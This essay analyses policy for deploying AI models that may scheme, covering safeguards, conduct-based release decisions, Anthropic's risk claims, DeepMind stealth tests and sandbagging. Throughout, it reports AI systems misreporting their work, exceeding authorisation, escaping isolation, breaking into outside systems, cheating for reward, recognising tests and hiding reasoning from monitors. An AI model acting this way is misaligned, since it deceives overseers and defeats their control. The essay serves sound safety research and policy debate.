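The agents reduced all ten failures, closing between 26% and 96% of the gap, according to Anthropic. The best methods also worked on a benchmark the agents had never seen and on models up to 4.7 times larger. For comparison, 28 human researchers with an average of 2.5 years in AI safety had up to eight hours each to propose a method. Their 30 ideas covered seven of the ten failures, and the agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven.

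Chen and colleagues warn against treating this as a direct comparison, because the humans could not test and revise their ideas, while the agents' result is the best of roughly 150 attempts and is partly due to luck. Chen and colleagues take the result as evidence for dividing the work so that agents find promising methods and people refine them.

The experiment was itself a small case of use under safeguards. A separate model read the code for each method before an agent could run it, and the researchers kept the test data out of the agents' reach. Later monitoring found cheating in 39 of 1,601 attempts, or 2.4%. Most of these agents had resubmitted an unchanged model in the hope of a luckier score, and none of the methods the researchers reported came from cheating. But a scheming model would try hard to evade detection, and Chen and colleagues note that their agents did not.

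The study gives less support to deploying models above the scheming threshold than it might seem to, because benchmarks already existed for all ten failures and long-term scheming isn't one of them. The August version had the bolder title *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, and "well-characterized" in the later title describes the limit fairly. A scheming model could hand over subtly flawed work on research that people find hard to check, one of the dangers that Balesni and colleagues list.

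It is also unclear whether the work needs a model that can scheme. In a further experiment, Claude Sonnet 5 spent about 60 hours improving an early version of Opus 4.8, a more capable model. The improved version scored 65% on an automated audit of the ten failures, compared with 72% for the Opus 4.8 that Anthropic released. If weaker models can do this, a developer could withhold its strongest model and keep much of the benefit. Supporters of deployment can plausibly answer that harder research will need stronger models, but they have not yet shown this.

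### When the next model outgrows the safeguards

Safeguards that hold for one model may fail for its successor. Staff at Anthropic and OpenAI have told the news site Axios that some unreleased models conceal their reasoning or give misleading explanations that satisfy human monitors, according to Business Standard's *AI safety debate intensifies as researchers warn of risks, UN seeks rules*. The sources are anonymous, and outsiders can't check their claims. OpenAI provides firmer evidence in its October policy paper, which concedes that in July its agents got past controls intended to isolate them, although the company had reduced some safeguards to test the agents fully.

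Supporters can reply that approval should cover one model in one setting and lapse when either changes, so the developer has to make its case again. Balesni and colleagues would also test models at regular intervals of general capability, which makes a sudden jump less likely to surprise the developer.

But the new safety case has to be good. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* (2026) argues that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before they continue any frontier training run that uses reinforcement learning. It also calls full safety cases an "aspirational north star". A developer that can't yet write a rigorous safety case for this year's model has little reason to be confident that it can write one for next year's.

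### A trigger that never says no

A developer with a deployment bar knows in advance when it must refuse to deploy a model, whereas one with a safeguard trigger can always add another safeguard and go ahead. A trigger formally allows the developer to refuse if it judges the remaining risk unacceptable. But in the process that the Frontier Model Forum describes, that judgement depends on factors that include "the deployment context and the broader risk landscape", and a developer could easily decide that the risk landscape includes the models its rivals are selling.

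The common reply is to add a second, higher threshold at which the first safeguards no longer suffice. Google DeepMind has published two levels much like this. Judging by the grades of scheming capability, the second threshold could go where models no longer have to plan their deceptions in their written reasoning, because people who monitor that reasoning may then find nothing wrong. Balesni and colleagues made this point about sandbagging in 2024. They thought a developer would find it much harder to show that its monitoring works against models that disguise their reasoning, and impossible for models that can hide it entirely. A model above the second threshold would be withheld until the developer had a new safeguard, such as a reliable way to detect hidden aims in the model's internal workings.

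In the invented example, with a 5% chance of harmful scheming, the second threshold is the point where the developer can no longer show that its safeguards work 86% of the time. The threshold should be somewhat below the point where the safeguards actually fail, because tests may understate what a model can do.

Crossing the second threshold also has to block deployment. OpenAI has an upper threshold for hacking ability, called Critical, and by August 2026 it had preliminary evidence that its Astra model might reach it. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* explains that the company responded with stronger safeguards and slower development. That was a serious response, but if every higher threshold calls only for more safeguards, the rule still never blocks deployment. If crossing the upper threshold does block deployment until better evidence arrives,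 the rule is a liftable deployment bar, set higher than most supporters of a bar would like, and the two camps would then be arguing about where to set it.

### After release

Commercial pressure may weaken safeguards once a model is on sale. Monitoring delays answers, uses computing power and sometimes blocks harmless requests. Customers notice these effects but not the harm that safeguards prevent. In the invented example, the developer bears a tenth of the harm. If it relaxes its monitoring so that its safeguards work 80% of the time instead of 90%, its own expected loss rises by only $500 million, and it gains whenever lighter monitoring is worth more than that.

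ITPro reports that California has sued OpenAI, alleging a culture that "prioritizes growth and rapid model development over safety and accountability". The allegation is unproven, but any company that sells a model has an incentive to put growth and speed ahead of safety.

Supporters can reply that a developer could commit itself before release by publishing its conditions for deploying the model, requiring the same approval to relax a safeguard as to release the model, and letting outside auditors check that the conditions still hold. OpenAI's new auditors are supposed to follow its safeguards over longer periods, which should help. The 11-day halt is also some evidence that a company will interrupt its work for the sake of safety. But OpenAI was halting training and evaluation. Withdrawing a product that thousands of businesses depend on would be much harder, and it gets harder as a staged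 release progresses.

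## The case for deciding by the model's conduct rather than its capability

Withholding a model and deploying it under safeguards are both responses to a finding that the model can scheme. That finding helps a developer tell dangerous models from safe ones only while some useful models can't scheme. Once all useful models can, the developer needs another test. On a third view, developers should decide by conduct, releasing models that behave well and withholding those that don't, however capable they are.

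The premise looks plausible. OpenAI has since released GPT-6.2 Astra. Its system card, a safety document quoted by Mowshowitz, reports that the model showed more signs of recognising tests than GPT-6 Astra and was better in some tests at evading monitors that read its chain of thought. Both abilities contribute to a model's capability to scheme, and both grew within a few months.

A rule based on conduct would also let developers deploy the harmless models that a ban based on capability would withhold along with the dangerous ones, provided that developers can tell the two apart by testing their conduct.

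This view relies more heavily on evidence of alignment than the safety cases of 2024 did, where Balesni and colleagues gave it only a supporting role. In its system card for GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI calls alignment "the primary lever to prevent potential misaligned behavior" and describes monitoring as an additional layer of protection. The company also introduced an alignment evaluation that such a model must pass before its own staff can use it.

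### GPT-6.1 Astra

OpenAI had planned to launch GPT-6.1 Astra in October 2026. On 28 September, the day before its annual developer conference, it announced that it would not release the model to the public. According to Mint, which carried the Wall Street Journal's report, GPT-6.1 Astra was better than OpenAI's earlier models at writing and at finishing difficult tasks without help. But it was worse than its predecessor in two ways. It wasn't always honest with users about what it had and hadn't done, and it went beyond what they had authorised, pushing ahead without asking permission and at times turning to outside tools and services even when that might be unsafe.

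Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said the model "didn't quite meet the bar" on staying within scope and on how it reported its work, according to CBS News' *OpenAI holds off on releasing new model over safety concerns*. Jain described a trade-off between staying within scope and "avoiding laziness in terms of how the model actually pursues tasks" when they get difficult. GPT-6.1 Astra had improved on laziness.

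The coding agent from earlier illustrates the trade-off. Suppose it needs a file that it has no permission to open. A lazy agent gives up, a good one asks for access, and an over-eager one looks for another way in. Training that mostly rewards finished jobs will discourage giving up, but it may also teach the agent not to ask.

This was a bar on conduct, since Jain's reasons concerned what the model did in tests. Nobody at OpenAI is reported to have said that it had become too good at deception to release. OpenAI had already released GPT-6 Astra despite rating it Critical for hacking ability. It also put GPT-6.2 Astra on sale, which is better at some of the things a schemer needs. A strict bar on scheming capability would have given OpenAI more reason to withhold GPT-6.2 than GPT-6.

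The decision shows that a developer will sometimes give up a launch because of how a model behaves. OpenAI said it would concentrate on making future models safer instead of releasing GPT-6.1, and GPT-6.2 Astra followed. According to the system card that Mowshowitz quotes, GPT-6.2 did about as well as GPT-6 Astra on most alignment tests but was more likely to leave out known obstacles when reporting its work. That resembles one of the two faults for which OpenAI held back GPT-6.1. The fault may have been milder in GPT-6.2, or good results on other tests may have made up for it. Jain gave no pass mark, so outsiders can't tell whether GPT-6.2 met OpenAI's standard or OpenAI lowered it.

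A more basic problem is that OpenAI caught GPT-6.1 Astra because it misbehaved where testers could see it, whereas a scheming model would have told the truth in the tests and stayed within its authority.

### Anthropic's argument from ability, conduct and mitigation

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) argues much more fully that models are safe enough to use even though they sometimes misbehave. Its section on misalignment deals mainly with Claude Mythos 5 and an unreleased model called Model 2. The section makes eight claims, nearly all with an estimate of probability or risk in words rather than numbers.

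| Claim | Subject | Anthropic's judgement |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | The models have strong covert capabilities | Unlikely |
| 2 | Expected harm from known misalignment | Low |
| 3 | The models have unknown misalignment that is severe and pervasive | Very unlikely |
| 4 | Expected harm from unknown, severe misalignment that appears only in certain contexts | Low |
| 5 | Mitigation of catastrophic harm from known or context-dependent misalignment | Likely |
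| 6 | Mitigation of catastrophic harm from unknown pervasive misalignment | Somewhat likely |
| 7 | The list of ways in which harm could arise | Sufficient |
| 8 | Risk from misalignment that someone engineers on purpose | Low |

"Covert capabilities" resemble stealth but include hidden reasoning and planning as well as hidden action. Misalignment is "pervasive" if it appears across a broad range of inputs, so that training or testing would probably reveal it, and "context-dependent" if it appears only under conditions narrow enough for testers to miss.

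Anthropic divides the risk that arises without anyone's intending it into known misalignment, unknown pervasive misalignment and unknown context-dependent misalignment. For each of these it multiplies three things:

risk = P(the misalignment exists) × expected harm if it exists × share of that harm not prevented

The total risk is the sum of three products, one for each kind of misalignment. For known misalignment, the first factor is high because Anthropic has seen its models misbehave, so the argument depends on the harm being small (Claim 2) and on mitigation (Claim 5). For unknown pervasive misalignment, the argument depends mostly on the first factor being low (Claim 3), because Anthropic is much less sure that it could prevent the harm (Claim 6). For context-dependent misalignment, the argument depends on both low expected harm (Claim 4) and mitigation (Claim 5). Claims 7 and 8 are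 meant to justify leaving other risks out of the sum.

Claim 3 comes closest to a pure argument from conduct. Anthropic supports it with four lines of evidence. Two lead it to judge such misalignment "unlikely": its experience with earlier models and its assessment of the current models' alignment. The other two lead it to judge such misalignment "somewhat unlikely": experiments with training processes designed to produce bad behaviour and an examination of how it trained the current models. Taking all four together, Anthropic judges such misalignment "very unlikely".

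That step would be sound if the four kinds of evidence could fail independently, but they probably can't. A model that hides its aims well could mislead the people assessing it, and an earlier model with the same ability would have left an equally reassuring record. Much of the argument therefore depends on Claim 1. Anthropic acknowledges that many of the other claims fail if Claim 1 is false, as Mowshowitz notes in the commentary *Anthropic Risk Report*.

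Some invented numbers show how much this matters. Suppose that, if Claim 1 is true, there is a 2% chance of unknown pervasive misalignment and a 40% chance that Anthropic fails to stop the resulting harm, for a risk of 0.8%. If Claim 1 is false, suppose those chances are 10% and 90%, for a risk of 9%. Someone who is 90% sure of Claim 1 should then put the overall risk at about 1.6%, twice what it would be if Claim 1 were certain. More than half of that risk comes from the 10% chance that the models are better at hiding than Anthropic thinks.

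Depending on Claim 1 is awkward for the third view, whether or not tests can establish the claim, because that view was supposed to work when models can scheme. Anthropic's argument uses conduct as evidence, but it is persuasive largely because Anthropic believes that its models can't yet scheme well.

Mowshowitz accepts several of the claims for present models, including Claim 3, but finds many of the arguments for them weak. His best objection concerns the line between pervasive and context-dependent misalignment. He points out that the context that triggers the bad behaviour could be the model's confidence that it is not in training or a test. That would be deceptive alignment, which would fall under Claim 4, and he thinks Anthropic offers little support for that claim beyond its experience so far. He also rejects Claim 6, because developers are unlikely to have mitigated pervasive misalignment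 that nobody has detected.

On Claim 7, Anthropic lists eight routes to catastrophe, such as a model undermining safety research, poisoning the training data of later models, or copying itself out of the company's control. Mowshowitz doubts that dealing with these eight gives much assurance about others, especially when the same people wrote the list and answered it. The definition of misalignment also leaves out honest mistakes, although he thinks most of the damage in OpenAI's July incident was incidental.

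Anthropic rated the overall risk "low", up from "very low" in its previous assessment. It thought the arguments probably still supported "very low", but raised the rating because its models had broken into outside systems during cybersecurity tests. The company found out only when OpenAI's troubles prompted it to review its records. That delay bears directly on Claim 5, which relies on noticing misbehaviour in time. Mowshowitz leans towards "medium", though he adds that nobody has strictly defined the labels.

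Outside checking of the argument has been limited. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) examined it on METR's behalf in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. METR is a non-profit that evaluates AI models. They call their review "relatively lightweight" and based it solely on Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic could have vetoed or redacted the review but redacted nothing. According to a heading in Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, METR questions the methodology but affirms that the risk is low.

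Anthropic has not expressed more confidence in its later statements. It kept the rating at "low rather than very low" when it assessed Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1. In October it told investors that its monitoring does not cover every deployment and that models have become better at concealing misaligned objectives, according to IBTimes UK's *Anthropic Warns Its Own AI Could Undermine Safety Research*. It also warned that a model able to influence its own evaluation could make the result look too good.

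A model's good conduct doesn't oblige Anthropic to release it. Anthropic uses Model 2 internally but said in August that it had no plans to release the model, as Axios reported in *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026).

### Would a schemer pass?

Supporters of a deployment bar raise the central objection to judging by conduct, which is that a model that can scheme may simply pass the tests. How serious this objection is depends on how often models recognise tests and what they do then.

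Apollo Research and OpenAI reported the first substantial numbers on training covert behaviour out of models in *Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training* (Schoen, Nitishinskaya, Balesni et al., 2025). They taught two OpenAI models, o3 and o4-mini, a written set of principles against acting covertly and trained them to reason from those principles before acting. They then measured how often the models acted covertly, such as by secretly breaking a rule or underperforming on purpose, in 26 evaluations that differed from the training. The rate fell from 13% to 0.4% for o3 and from 8.7% to 0.3% for o4-mini.

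Covert actions fell roughly thirtyfold, but the models also often wrote that they were probably being tested. The researchers altered the models' reasoning to make them more or less aware of being tested. Covert actions became rarer when awareness increased and more common when it decreased, so the researchers could not rule out that part of the improvement came from the models recognising tests. This kind of training could also teach a model to hide its scheming better instead of giving it up, and the test scores would be much the same either way.

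An experiment in Anthropic's August report shows the effect more starkly. Anthropic trained an early snapshot of Claude Opus 4.8 to chase reward by cheating, to see how far the habit would spread. By Mowshowitz's account, the model cheated often on a set of coding tasks. It cheated significantly less when the researchers presented the same set-up as a test for cheating, often reasoning that the test called for this behaviour. Presenting the set-up as a test had no significant effect on the model before this training. In settings with no hint of a reward or a grader, the trained model looked fairly well aligned. A developer who tested it only in such settings, or told it what the test was for, could easily have thought it better aligned than it was.

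Apollo has since measured how often newer models mention that they may be in a test of alignment. According to Forkast, a trade news site, it found this in 43% of samples from a version of GPT-5.5 but only 16% from GPT-5.6 Sol. Forkast reports elsewhere that the figure was 41.1% for GPT-6 Astra at high reasoning effort. These figures cover only the awareness that a model states, and a model can recognise a test without saying so. The drop to 16% is therefore not necessarily good news, and the three numbers do not establish a trend.

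The usefulness of tests of conduct depends heavily on whether a model recognises nearer 40% or 100% of them. Suppose a scheming model misbehaves in 1% of the situations it believes are real, and a developer runs 1,000 tests. If the model recognises 41% of the tests, it believes the other 590 are real, and the developer has a 99.7% chance of seeing it misbehave at least once. If it recognises 99%, only ten seem real, and the chance falls below 10%. Tests can therefore still catch a model that recognises many of them, provided that it acts whenever it fails to spot a test. A more careful schemer would behave well whenever it was in doubt, so it would need only to be confident about a few real opportunities, not to recognise every test.

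Against this, OpenAI reported in a December 2026 post on how it measures alignment that models that do a lot of "metagaming" respected warnings more often in production than in similar test cases. Metagaming means reasoning about how a task will be scored or overseen instead of about the task itself, so one would expect these models to behave better in tests. Models that scored better in the test also tended to do better in production, so the test was still useful for comparing models.

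This seems to contradict the 2025 study, but OpenAI offers a partial explanation, that the gap depends on what a model thinks the test is for. A model that suspects its honesty is being tested will be more honest. If it thinks its persistence is being tested, it may treat a warning as an artificial obstacle and push past it, though it would stop at the same warning in real work. On this reading, a model that recognises a test behaves as it thinks the tester wants, so its score can be either too low or too high.

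The result is therefore reassuring about ordinary misconduct but provides little evidence about scheming. It concerns whether models heed warnings, which they encounter many times a day. A deceptively aligned model would heed them in production too, until it had something to gain from ignoring one. OpenAI doesn't claim otherwise, and says in the same post that it may overestimate or underestimate misbehaviour because models can recognise tests.

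OpenAI combines several kinds of evidence. Besides running fixed tests, it watches how models behave in training and internal work, where one agent switched off security alerts because it misread an instruction not to send messages. It also has models continue real conversations while another model simulates the tools, which makes the test harder to recognise until a simulated tool returns something odd. Finally, it gives auditing agents a lot of computing power to search for situations in which a model misbehaves, and these agents have found models using other people's credentials and inventing replacement records without telling the user. Together, these methods should catch most careless models, but each works only if the model misbehaves while it is being watched.

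The best evidence of conduct comes from real use. METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's earlier sabotage report on Claude Opus 4.6 and agreed that the risk was very low but not negligible, though it found several of the supporting claims weak. It admitted that it would have been less confident if the public had not already been using the model for weeks without major incidents. That is reasonable, but a developer deciding whether to release a model doesn't have this evidence yet. It can use evidence from the model's predecessors, as Anthropic does, but that evidence is weaker if the new model is much better at hiding misconduct.

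Safety also depends more on models' limited capability than the focus on conduct suggests. Redwood Research examined Anthropic's claim that its assessment of Claude Mythos Preview would probably have caught the model if it had been coherently misaligned, that is, consistently pursuing some goal its developers wouldn't want. Redwood thinks such assessments aren't critical yet, because models at that level of capability seem unlikely to cause a catastrophe anyway. This reason for reassurance won't last if models keep improving.

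### Is the evidence of scheming over-read?

Some researchers think people worry about hidden aims in AI models more than the evidence warrants. *Lessons from a Chimp* (Summerfield, Luettgau, Dubois and colleagues, 2025) compares research on AI scheming with attempts in the 1960s and 1970s to teach apes sign language. The ape researchers were fond of their animals and impressed by striking anecdotes, and they overestimated how much language the apes had. When the psychologist Herbert Terrace reviewed film of a chimpanzee called Nim, he found that many of the chimp's signs followed prompts from his teachers.

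Summerfield and colleagues see similar habits in work on scheming. Researchers report vivid single cases, often without a control condition, and describe them in words that assume intentions, such as "pretends" or "wants". Some scenarios come close to asking for the behaviour. If a researcher tells a model to reach a goal at all costs and leaves it only a dishonest way to get there, its dishonesty may just be obedience. A fair test would run the same scenario without the instruction and compare how often the model is dishonest. Summerfield and colleagues want clearer theories and better experiments before anyone infers that models have hidden aims, but they don't conclude that scheming is impossible or not worth studying.

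Much of the early work deserved the criticism, and some of the criticism still applies. In 2026, Lynch, Hughes and colleagues described agents that covertly changed code, helped users commit fraud and mislabelled transcripts to influence what happened later, but these cases all came from simulations.

Other work has answered part of the critics' objection. The anti-scheming study measured rates across many environments and changed the models' awareness to see the effect, which is the kind of control the critics asked for. There are also real incidents now, such as those in *Scheming in the wild* and the July 2026 attack by OpenAI's agents, which nobody had prompted to misbehave for a paper.

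Real incidents are less conclusive about motive. IBTimes UK reports that Anthropic investigated how its own models had broken into outside systems and found no evidence that they had pursued goals beyond their assigned tasks or tried to evade oversight. Anthropic has an interest in that conclusion, but it fits what Summerfield and colleagues would expect. The faults of GPT-6.1 Astra also fit, because they look more like excessive zeal than a secret plan.

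A developer that judges by conduct can often act without determining the model's motive. OpenAI didn't have to decide whether GPT-6.1 Astra meant to deceive anyone before holding it back. But motive affects how far the developer can trust a good test result. An over-eager model has no reason to wait until after testing to misbehave, so it will probably misbehave in tests as well, and a developer that finds few problems can be somewhat reassured. If Summerfield and colleagues are right about current models, tests of conduct work better than the central objection implies.

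Good behaviour in contrived situations calls for the same scepticism as bad behaviour. In both cases the model may have been doing what the researchers seemed to want, so even a hundred such results are weak evidence of good aims or of scheming.

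## Whether tests can show that a model is unable to scheme

A policy of withholding models that can scheme, or of deploying them only under safeguards, needs a test that separates them from models that can't. Judging models by their conduct requires such a test too, because a clean record is much stronger evidence of good conduct if the model is bad at hiding things. It is fairly easy to show that a model can scheme, since deceiving its overseers in a simulation demonstrates the ability. Showing that a model can't is harder, because a model that fails the test may lack the ability, may have an ability the testers didn't bring out, or may have chosen to fail.

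### From failed tests to an argument

To make an inability argument, testers first identify a kind of harm and the abilities a model would need to cause it by scheming. They then give the model tasks that require those abilities but are easier than causing the harm. Failing these tasks is strong evidence that the model couldn't cause the harm by scheming, just as someone who can't swim a length of a pool won't swim the English Channel. Passing them is only weak evidence that it could, since most people who can swim a length couldn't swim the Channel either.

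*Evaluating Frontier Models for Stealth and Situational Awareness*, a 2025 paper by Phuong, Zimmermann and colleagues at Google DeepMind, makes such an argument. They claim that a model needs two abilities to do severe harm by scheming: basic situational awareness, because it must understand its position to choose a strategy, and stealth at the level of the most skilled people, which they put at the 95th percentile. They base the stealth requirement on a comparison with employees. Code review and security monitoring have historically stopped all but the most skilled insiders from sabotaging a company, so a model under similar oversight would need similar skill.

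Severe harm requires both situational awareness and stealth, so the argument holds if the model lacks either one. A model could pass every test of situational awareness and still count as unable to do severe harm if it did badly enough on tests of stealth.

The comparison with employees looks like the weakest step, because it holds only if the developer watches its models as closely as a company watches its staff. A model that nobody is watching can do harm without hiding anything. Anthropic's models were able to break into outside systems because a misconfiguration had connected their tests to the internet. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) dates one of the four break-ins to January 2026, but the company identified it only after it began gathering transcripts for METR in August. The sessions involved roughly 10 to 34 hours of active work, according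 to IBTimes UK.

### The DeepMind tests

The tests measure what a model can do when asked, so the testers tell it to be stealthy or to break rules. In each of the five stealth tests, the model has an official job and a secret side task, and an automated monitor watches its actions. The monitor can't read the model's chain of thought, because Phuong and colleagues want their argument to hold even for a developer that doesn't monitor the chain of thought.

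A model passes a stealth test by beating the better half of the people who tried it. The table gives the best result by any model.

| Stealth test | Best model | People | Any model passed? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Make a user miss a meeting and leave no evidence | 65 out of 100 (Gemini 2.5 Deep Think) | 76 | No |
| Steer a person towards the weaker job candidate without arousing suspicion | 45% (Gemini 2.5 Flash) | 32% | Yes |
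| Resolve support tickets faster by breaking rules, despite spot checks | 49% of the maximum (Gemini 2.5 Deep Think) | Close to the best models | Yes |
| Slip forbidden information past a fallible monitor that reads every email | 15.5% (Gemini 2.5 Pro) | 56% | No |
| Slip it past a perfect monitor that reads only some emails | 35% (Gemini 2.5 Pro) | Slightly lower | Yes |

In the eleven tests of situational awareness, the model works as an agent on a simulated user's computer. Something in its own set-up stops it from finishing the task, and it isn't told what. It has to notice the obstacle and understand its own situation well enough to deal with it. It passes if it succeeds in at least 20% of its attempts.

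Phuong and colleagues tested seven models: three versions of Gemini 2.5, OpenAI's GPT-4o and o1, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek R1. They would no longer argue that a model was unable to scheme if it passed at least nine of eleven situational awareness tests and at least four of five stealth tests. Deep Think, a version of Gemini 2.5 that reasons for longer, passed three of the situational awareness tests, and no other model passed more than two. Four of those tests were not solved even once by any model. Gemini 2.5 Pro did best on stealth, passing two tests. Phuong and colleagues concluded that none of the models posed a severe risk from scheming.

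That conclusion seems right for those models, but the margin was thinner than their discussion suggests. They write that two stealth tests were each passed by at least one model, but their results table lists a third, the support-ticket test, which Deep Think passed. They also write that models averaged below 20 out of 100 on the missed-meeting test, but Deep Think scored 65. Deep Think didn't take the hiring test, which the other two Gemini models passed.

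The human scores are also unreliable. They come from only five people on the missed-meeting test, another five on the support tickets and seven on the partly monitored emails. Phuong and colleagues suspect that people did badly on the support tickets because the task was long and they took it less seriously than the models did.

In the hiring test, people working alone chose the better candidate 97% of the time. With a secretly hostile assistant, they chose the worse one in 35% to 56% of cases, depending on whether the assistant was a human researcher or a model. Phuong and colleagues found no sophisticated deception in the transcripts. The models mostly reframed facts, while human saboteurs lied more and sometimes got caught. The models also answered faster, so people relied on them more. When the researchers slowed Gemini 2.5 Pro down, its rate of undetected sabotage fell by eight percentage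 points. A model can evidently be dangerous in some jobs because it is quick and people are in a hurry, and a test of its skill at deception would not detect that danger.

### What newer models can do

Phuong and colleagues meant their argument to cover the models they tested and those models' immediate successors. It therefore doesn't apply to the leading models of late 2026, and the old scores don't show whether any of these would pass the same tests. Results on similar tests suggest that models have improved but still do worse than skilled people.

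One such test is SHADE-Arena, which pairs a legitimate job with a harmful side task that the model must finish without looking suspicious. According to *Covert Capabilities*, an online summary of Anthropic's evaluations, Claude Mythos Preview succeeded about 4–5% of the time, the highest rate of any model tested. The rate was 0–3% for Claude Opus 4.6 and less than 1% for Claude Sonnet 4.6.

METR found higher scores on a different test. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave METR access to their most capable internal models, including raw chains of thought, for its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026). URIBurner's (2026) summary of the findings gives a score of about 72% on a test of subverting oversight, compared with about 90% for human experts. According to the same summary, METR thought that agents inside these companies could plausibly start a small rogue deployment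 (one that runs without the company's permission) but couldn't make it hard to shut down.

A rule that a model is above the threshold if it "succeeds half the time" would put the best models of early 2026 above the threshold on METR's test and well below it on SHADE-Arena. A threshold therefore means little until the developer specifies the tasks and how it scores them. Neither set of results justifies calling these models unable to scheme in the sense that Phuong and colleagues could in 2025. It is more accurate to say that they are not yet reliable at it.

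### Anthropic's evidence on covert capability

The first claim in Anthropic's August *Risk Report* is that its models are *unlikely* to have *strong* covert capabilities, which is weaker than saying they are unable to scheme. Mowshowitz summarises the evidence as showing that the models are bad at reasoning without writing it down, at leaving things out of their written reasoning, at disguising their actions and at misbehaving selectively.

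These weaknesses reinforce one another, so together they are better evidence than a single low score. A model that can't plan silently has to write its plan down, and if it can't leave out the incriminating part, a monitor can find it. If a model can't judge when to misbehave, it will do so often enough for someone to notice.

Mowshowitz objects that the evidence comes from tests, and a model with strong covert capabilities might recognise a test and hide them. He also says the argument assumes Anthropic catches misbehaviour mainly by reading its models' reasoning. That fails if nobody is monitoring the reasoning, or if the model can tell when nobody is. He still thinks the claim is probably true for now, but expects it to become less true.

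Anthropic concedes much of this. The limitations it lists include that its models might have stronger covert capabilities than it believes, that the relevant capabilities might change suddenly with scale, and that models might recognise tests more often than it thinks. It was also less confident in an assessment of its unreleased Model 2 than in earlier reports, because its most concrete task-based tests "no longer capture increases in models' capabilities", as Axios reported. Once every new model gets nearly full marks on a test, a developer can't use it to tell whether the latest model is slightly or much better.

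Anthropic's earlier reports show how quickly the evidence that models are unable to scheme has weakened. In a pilot report on Claude Opus 4, Anthropic (2025) argued that the model was unreliable at complex work lasting more than tens of minutes and couldn't reliably cover its tracks even when asked to. By February 2026, in a passage quoted by SmarterX, Anthropic described Opus 4.6 as "significantly stronger than prior models" at quietly finishing suspicious side tasks. Its later report on Mythos Preview still rated the overall risk very low, but higher than for previous models.

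Another argument is that if the models had strong covert capabilities and used them, Anthropic would have seen some trace by now. Anthropic's first search for further break-ins, which covered roughly 141,000 transcripts, missed a set of tests that also had internet access, and so missed the January incident. Anthropic then searched about 481 million transcripts for signs of internet access and had Claude review the 9.2 million that were flagged. This search found the same four incidents and nothing else as bad. A search that large is reassuring about open misconduct but less so about covert misconduct, partly because the reviewer was also a Claude model. According to IBTimes UK, Anthropic acknowledged in its October filing to investors that AI systems assessing other models have themselves misbehaved.

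### Why a capable model might fail

Sandbagging is the most awkward explanation for a low score because the result looks the same as inability. Kumari's *Anthropic flags gaps in AI guardrails as models grow more capable* reports two reasons Anthropic gives for why a model might do it. The model might have a misaligned motive, such as improving its chances of deployment or reducing the monitoring it will face, or it might be reluctant to behave dishonestly. Anthropic adds that people could also instruct a model to underperform.

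Testers can easily overlook a model's reluctance. A stealth test requires a model to deceive someone, which a well-behaved model may be unwilling to do. OpenAI's o1 refused to do the missed-meeting test, so Phuong and colleagues had no score for it. A refusal is at least obvious, but if a model makes a half-hearted attempt, testers will probably record a lack of ability.

Phuong and colleagues took no measures against sandbagging. This was tolerable in 2025, because a model can't sandbag strategically unless it recognises that it is being tested and works out what it would gain from a low score, and the models they tested showed little awareness of their situation. But a model gets better at sandbagging as it acquires the abilities that the tests look for, so low scores become less trustworthy as models approach the threshold, where the results matter most.

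Balesni and colleagues describe a partial remedy, which is to train the model on examples of good performance. This is awkward to apply to stealth because the examples would be of successful deception, so a developer should presumably train a copy that it will never deploy. The examples must also be at least as good as what the model could do, which becomes difficult once models are as good as people at deception.

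Testers can also fail to bring out an ability that the model isn't hiding. Phuong and colleagues looked for good prompts for the Gemini models and reused the best ones for the other models, so they are less confident in the other models' results. They also found that models often failed the situational awareness tests because they didn't notice the obstacle. When told about the relevant part of their set-up, the models succeeded far more often. A company that deploys an agent may well supply that information in the agent's ordinary documentation.

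Ability can also jump between models in the same family. On the missed-meeting test, Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 18 out of 100 and Deep Think scored 65. On a test that required understanding a system of file permissions, Pro succeeded 22% of the time and Deep Think 78%. A developer that had tested only Pro would have had no warning of this jump. Developers should therefore test a model at the highest reasoning effort that anyone will be able to use.

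Another difficulty is that no test matches deployment. The tests are easier than real scheming in some ways, since the testers give the model its secret aim, tell it to be stealthy and assign it a fairly short task. Phuong and colleagues kept the difficulty low on purpose so that failure would be evidence of inability. But the tests may also be harder in some ways, because a real workplace may have weaker monitoring, colleagues who trust the agent, and months in which to learn how things work.

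### What fifty failures prove

Phuong and colleagues gave each model 50 attempts at each test, and many models never succeeded on some of them. Suppose a model's true success rate is s and its attempts are independent. The chance that it fails all 50 is

(1 − s)^50

The 95% upper bound is the value of s that makes this chance 5%. It comes to 1 − 0.05^(1/50), or 5.8%. Dividing three by the number of attempts gives a quick approximation of 6%. Phuong and colleagues report a slightly higher bound of 7.1% because they use a two-sided interval.

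So 50 failures are consistent with a model that succeeds about once in 17 attempts. Bringing the bound down takes many more.

| Attempts, all failed | 95% upper bound on the success rate |
|---|---|
| 5 | 45% |
| 50 | 5.8% |
| 300 | 1.0% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% |

Whether 5.8% is low enough depends on the harm. If one success is enough to cause the harm and failed attempts go unnoticed, a model with that success rate has a 70% chance of succeeding at least once in 20 tries. If someone catches the first failure and stops the model, its chance is 5.8%. If the harm requires ten undetected acts in a row, even a model that succeeds at each one 90% of the time completes all ten only 35% of the time. Fifty failures are therefore good evidence against a long campaign of sabotage, but not against a single lucky act.

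This assumes that the model was trying to succeed. If it recognised 45 of the 50 attempts as tests and failed those on purpose, only five attempts count and the bound rises to 45%. If it did this on all 50, the results give no bound.

The calculation also assumes that the tasks are representative. If they aren't, the upper bound can be far too low, as the DeepMind results show. Claude 3.7 Sonnet failed all 50 attempts at each of eight of the eleven situational awareness tests, for a total of 400 failures. A developer that had run only those eight tests and assumed they were representative would have put the upper bound on its success rate at 0.75%. On the other three tests, Claude succeeded 18%, 73% and 90% of the time. Repeating a task only helps the developer measure the model's ability at that task, so beyond a certain point it should add more kinds of task instead.

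### Which mistake costs more

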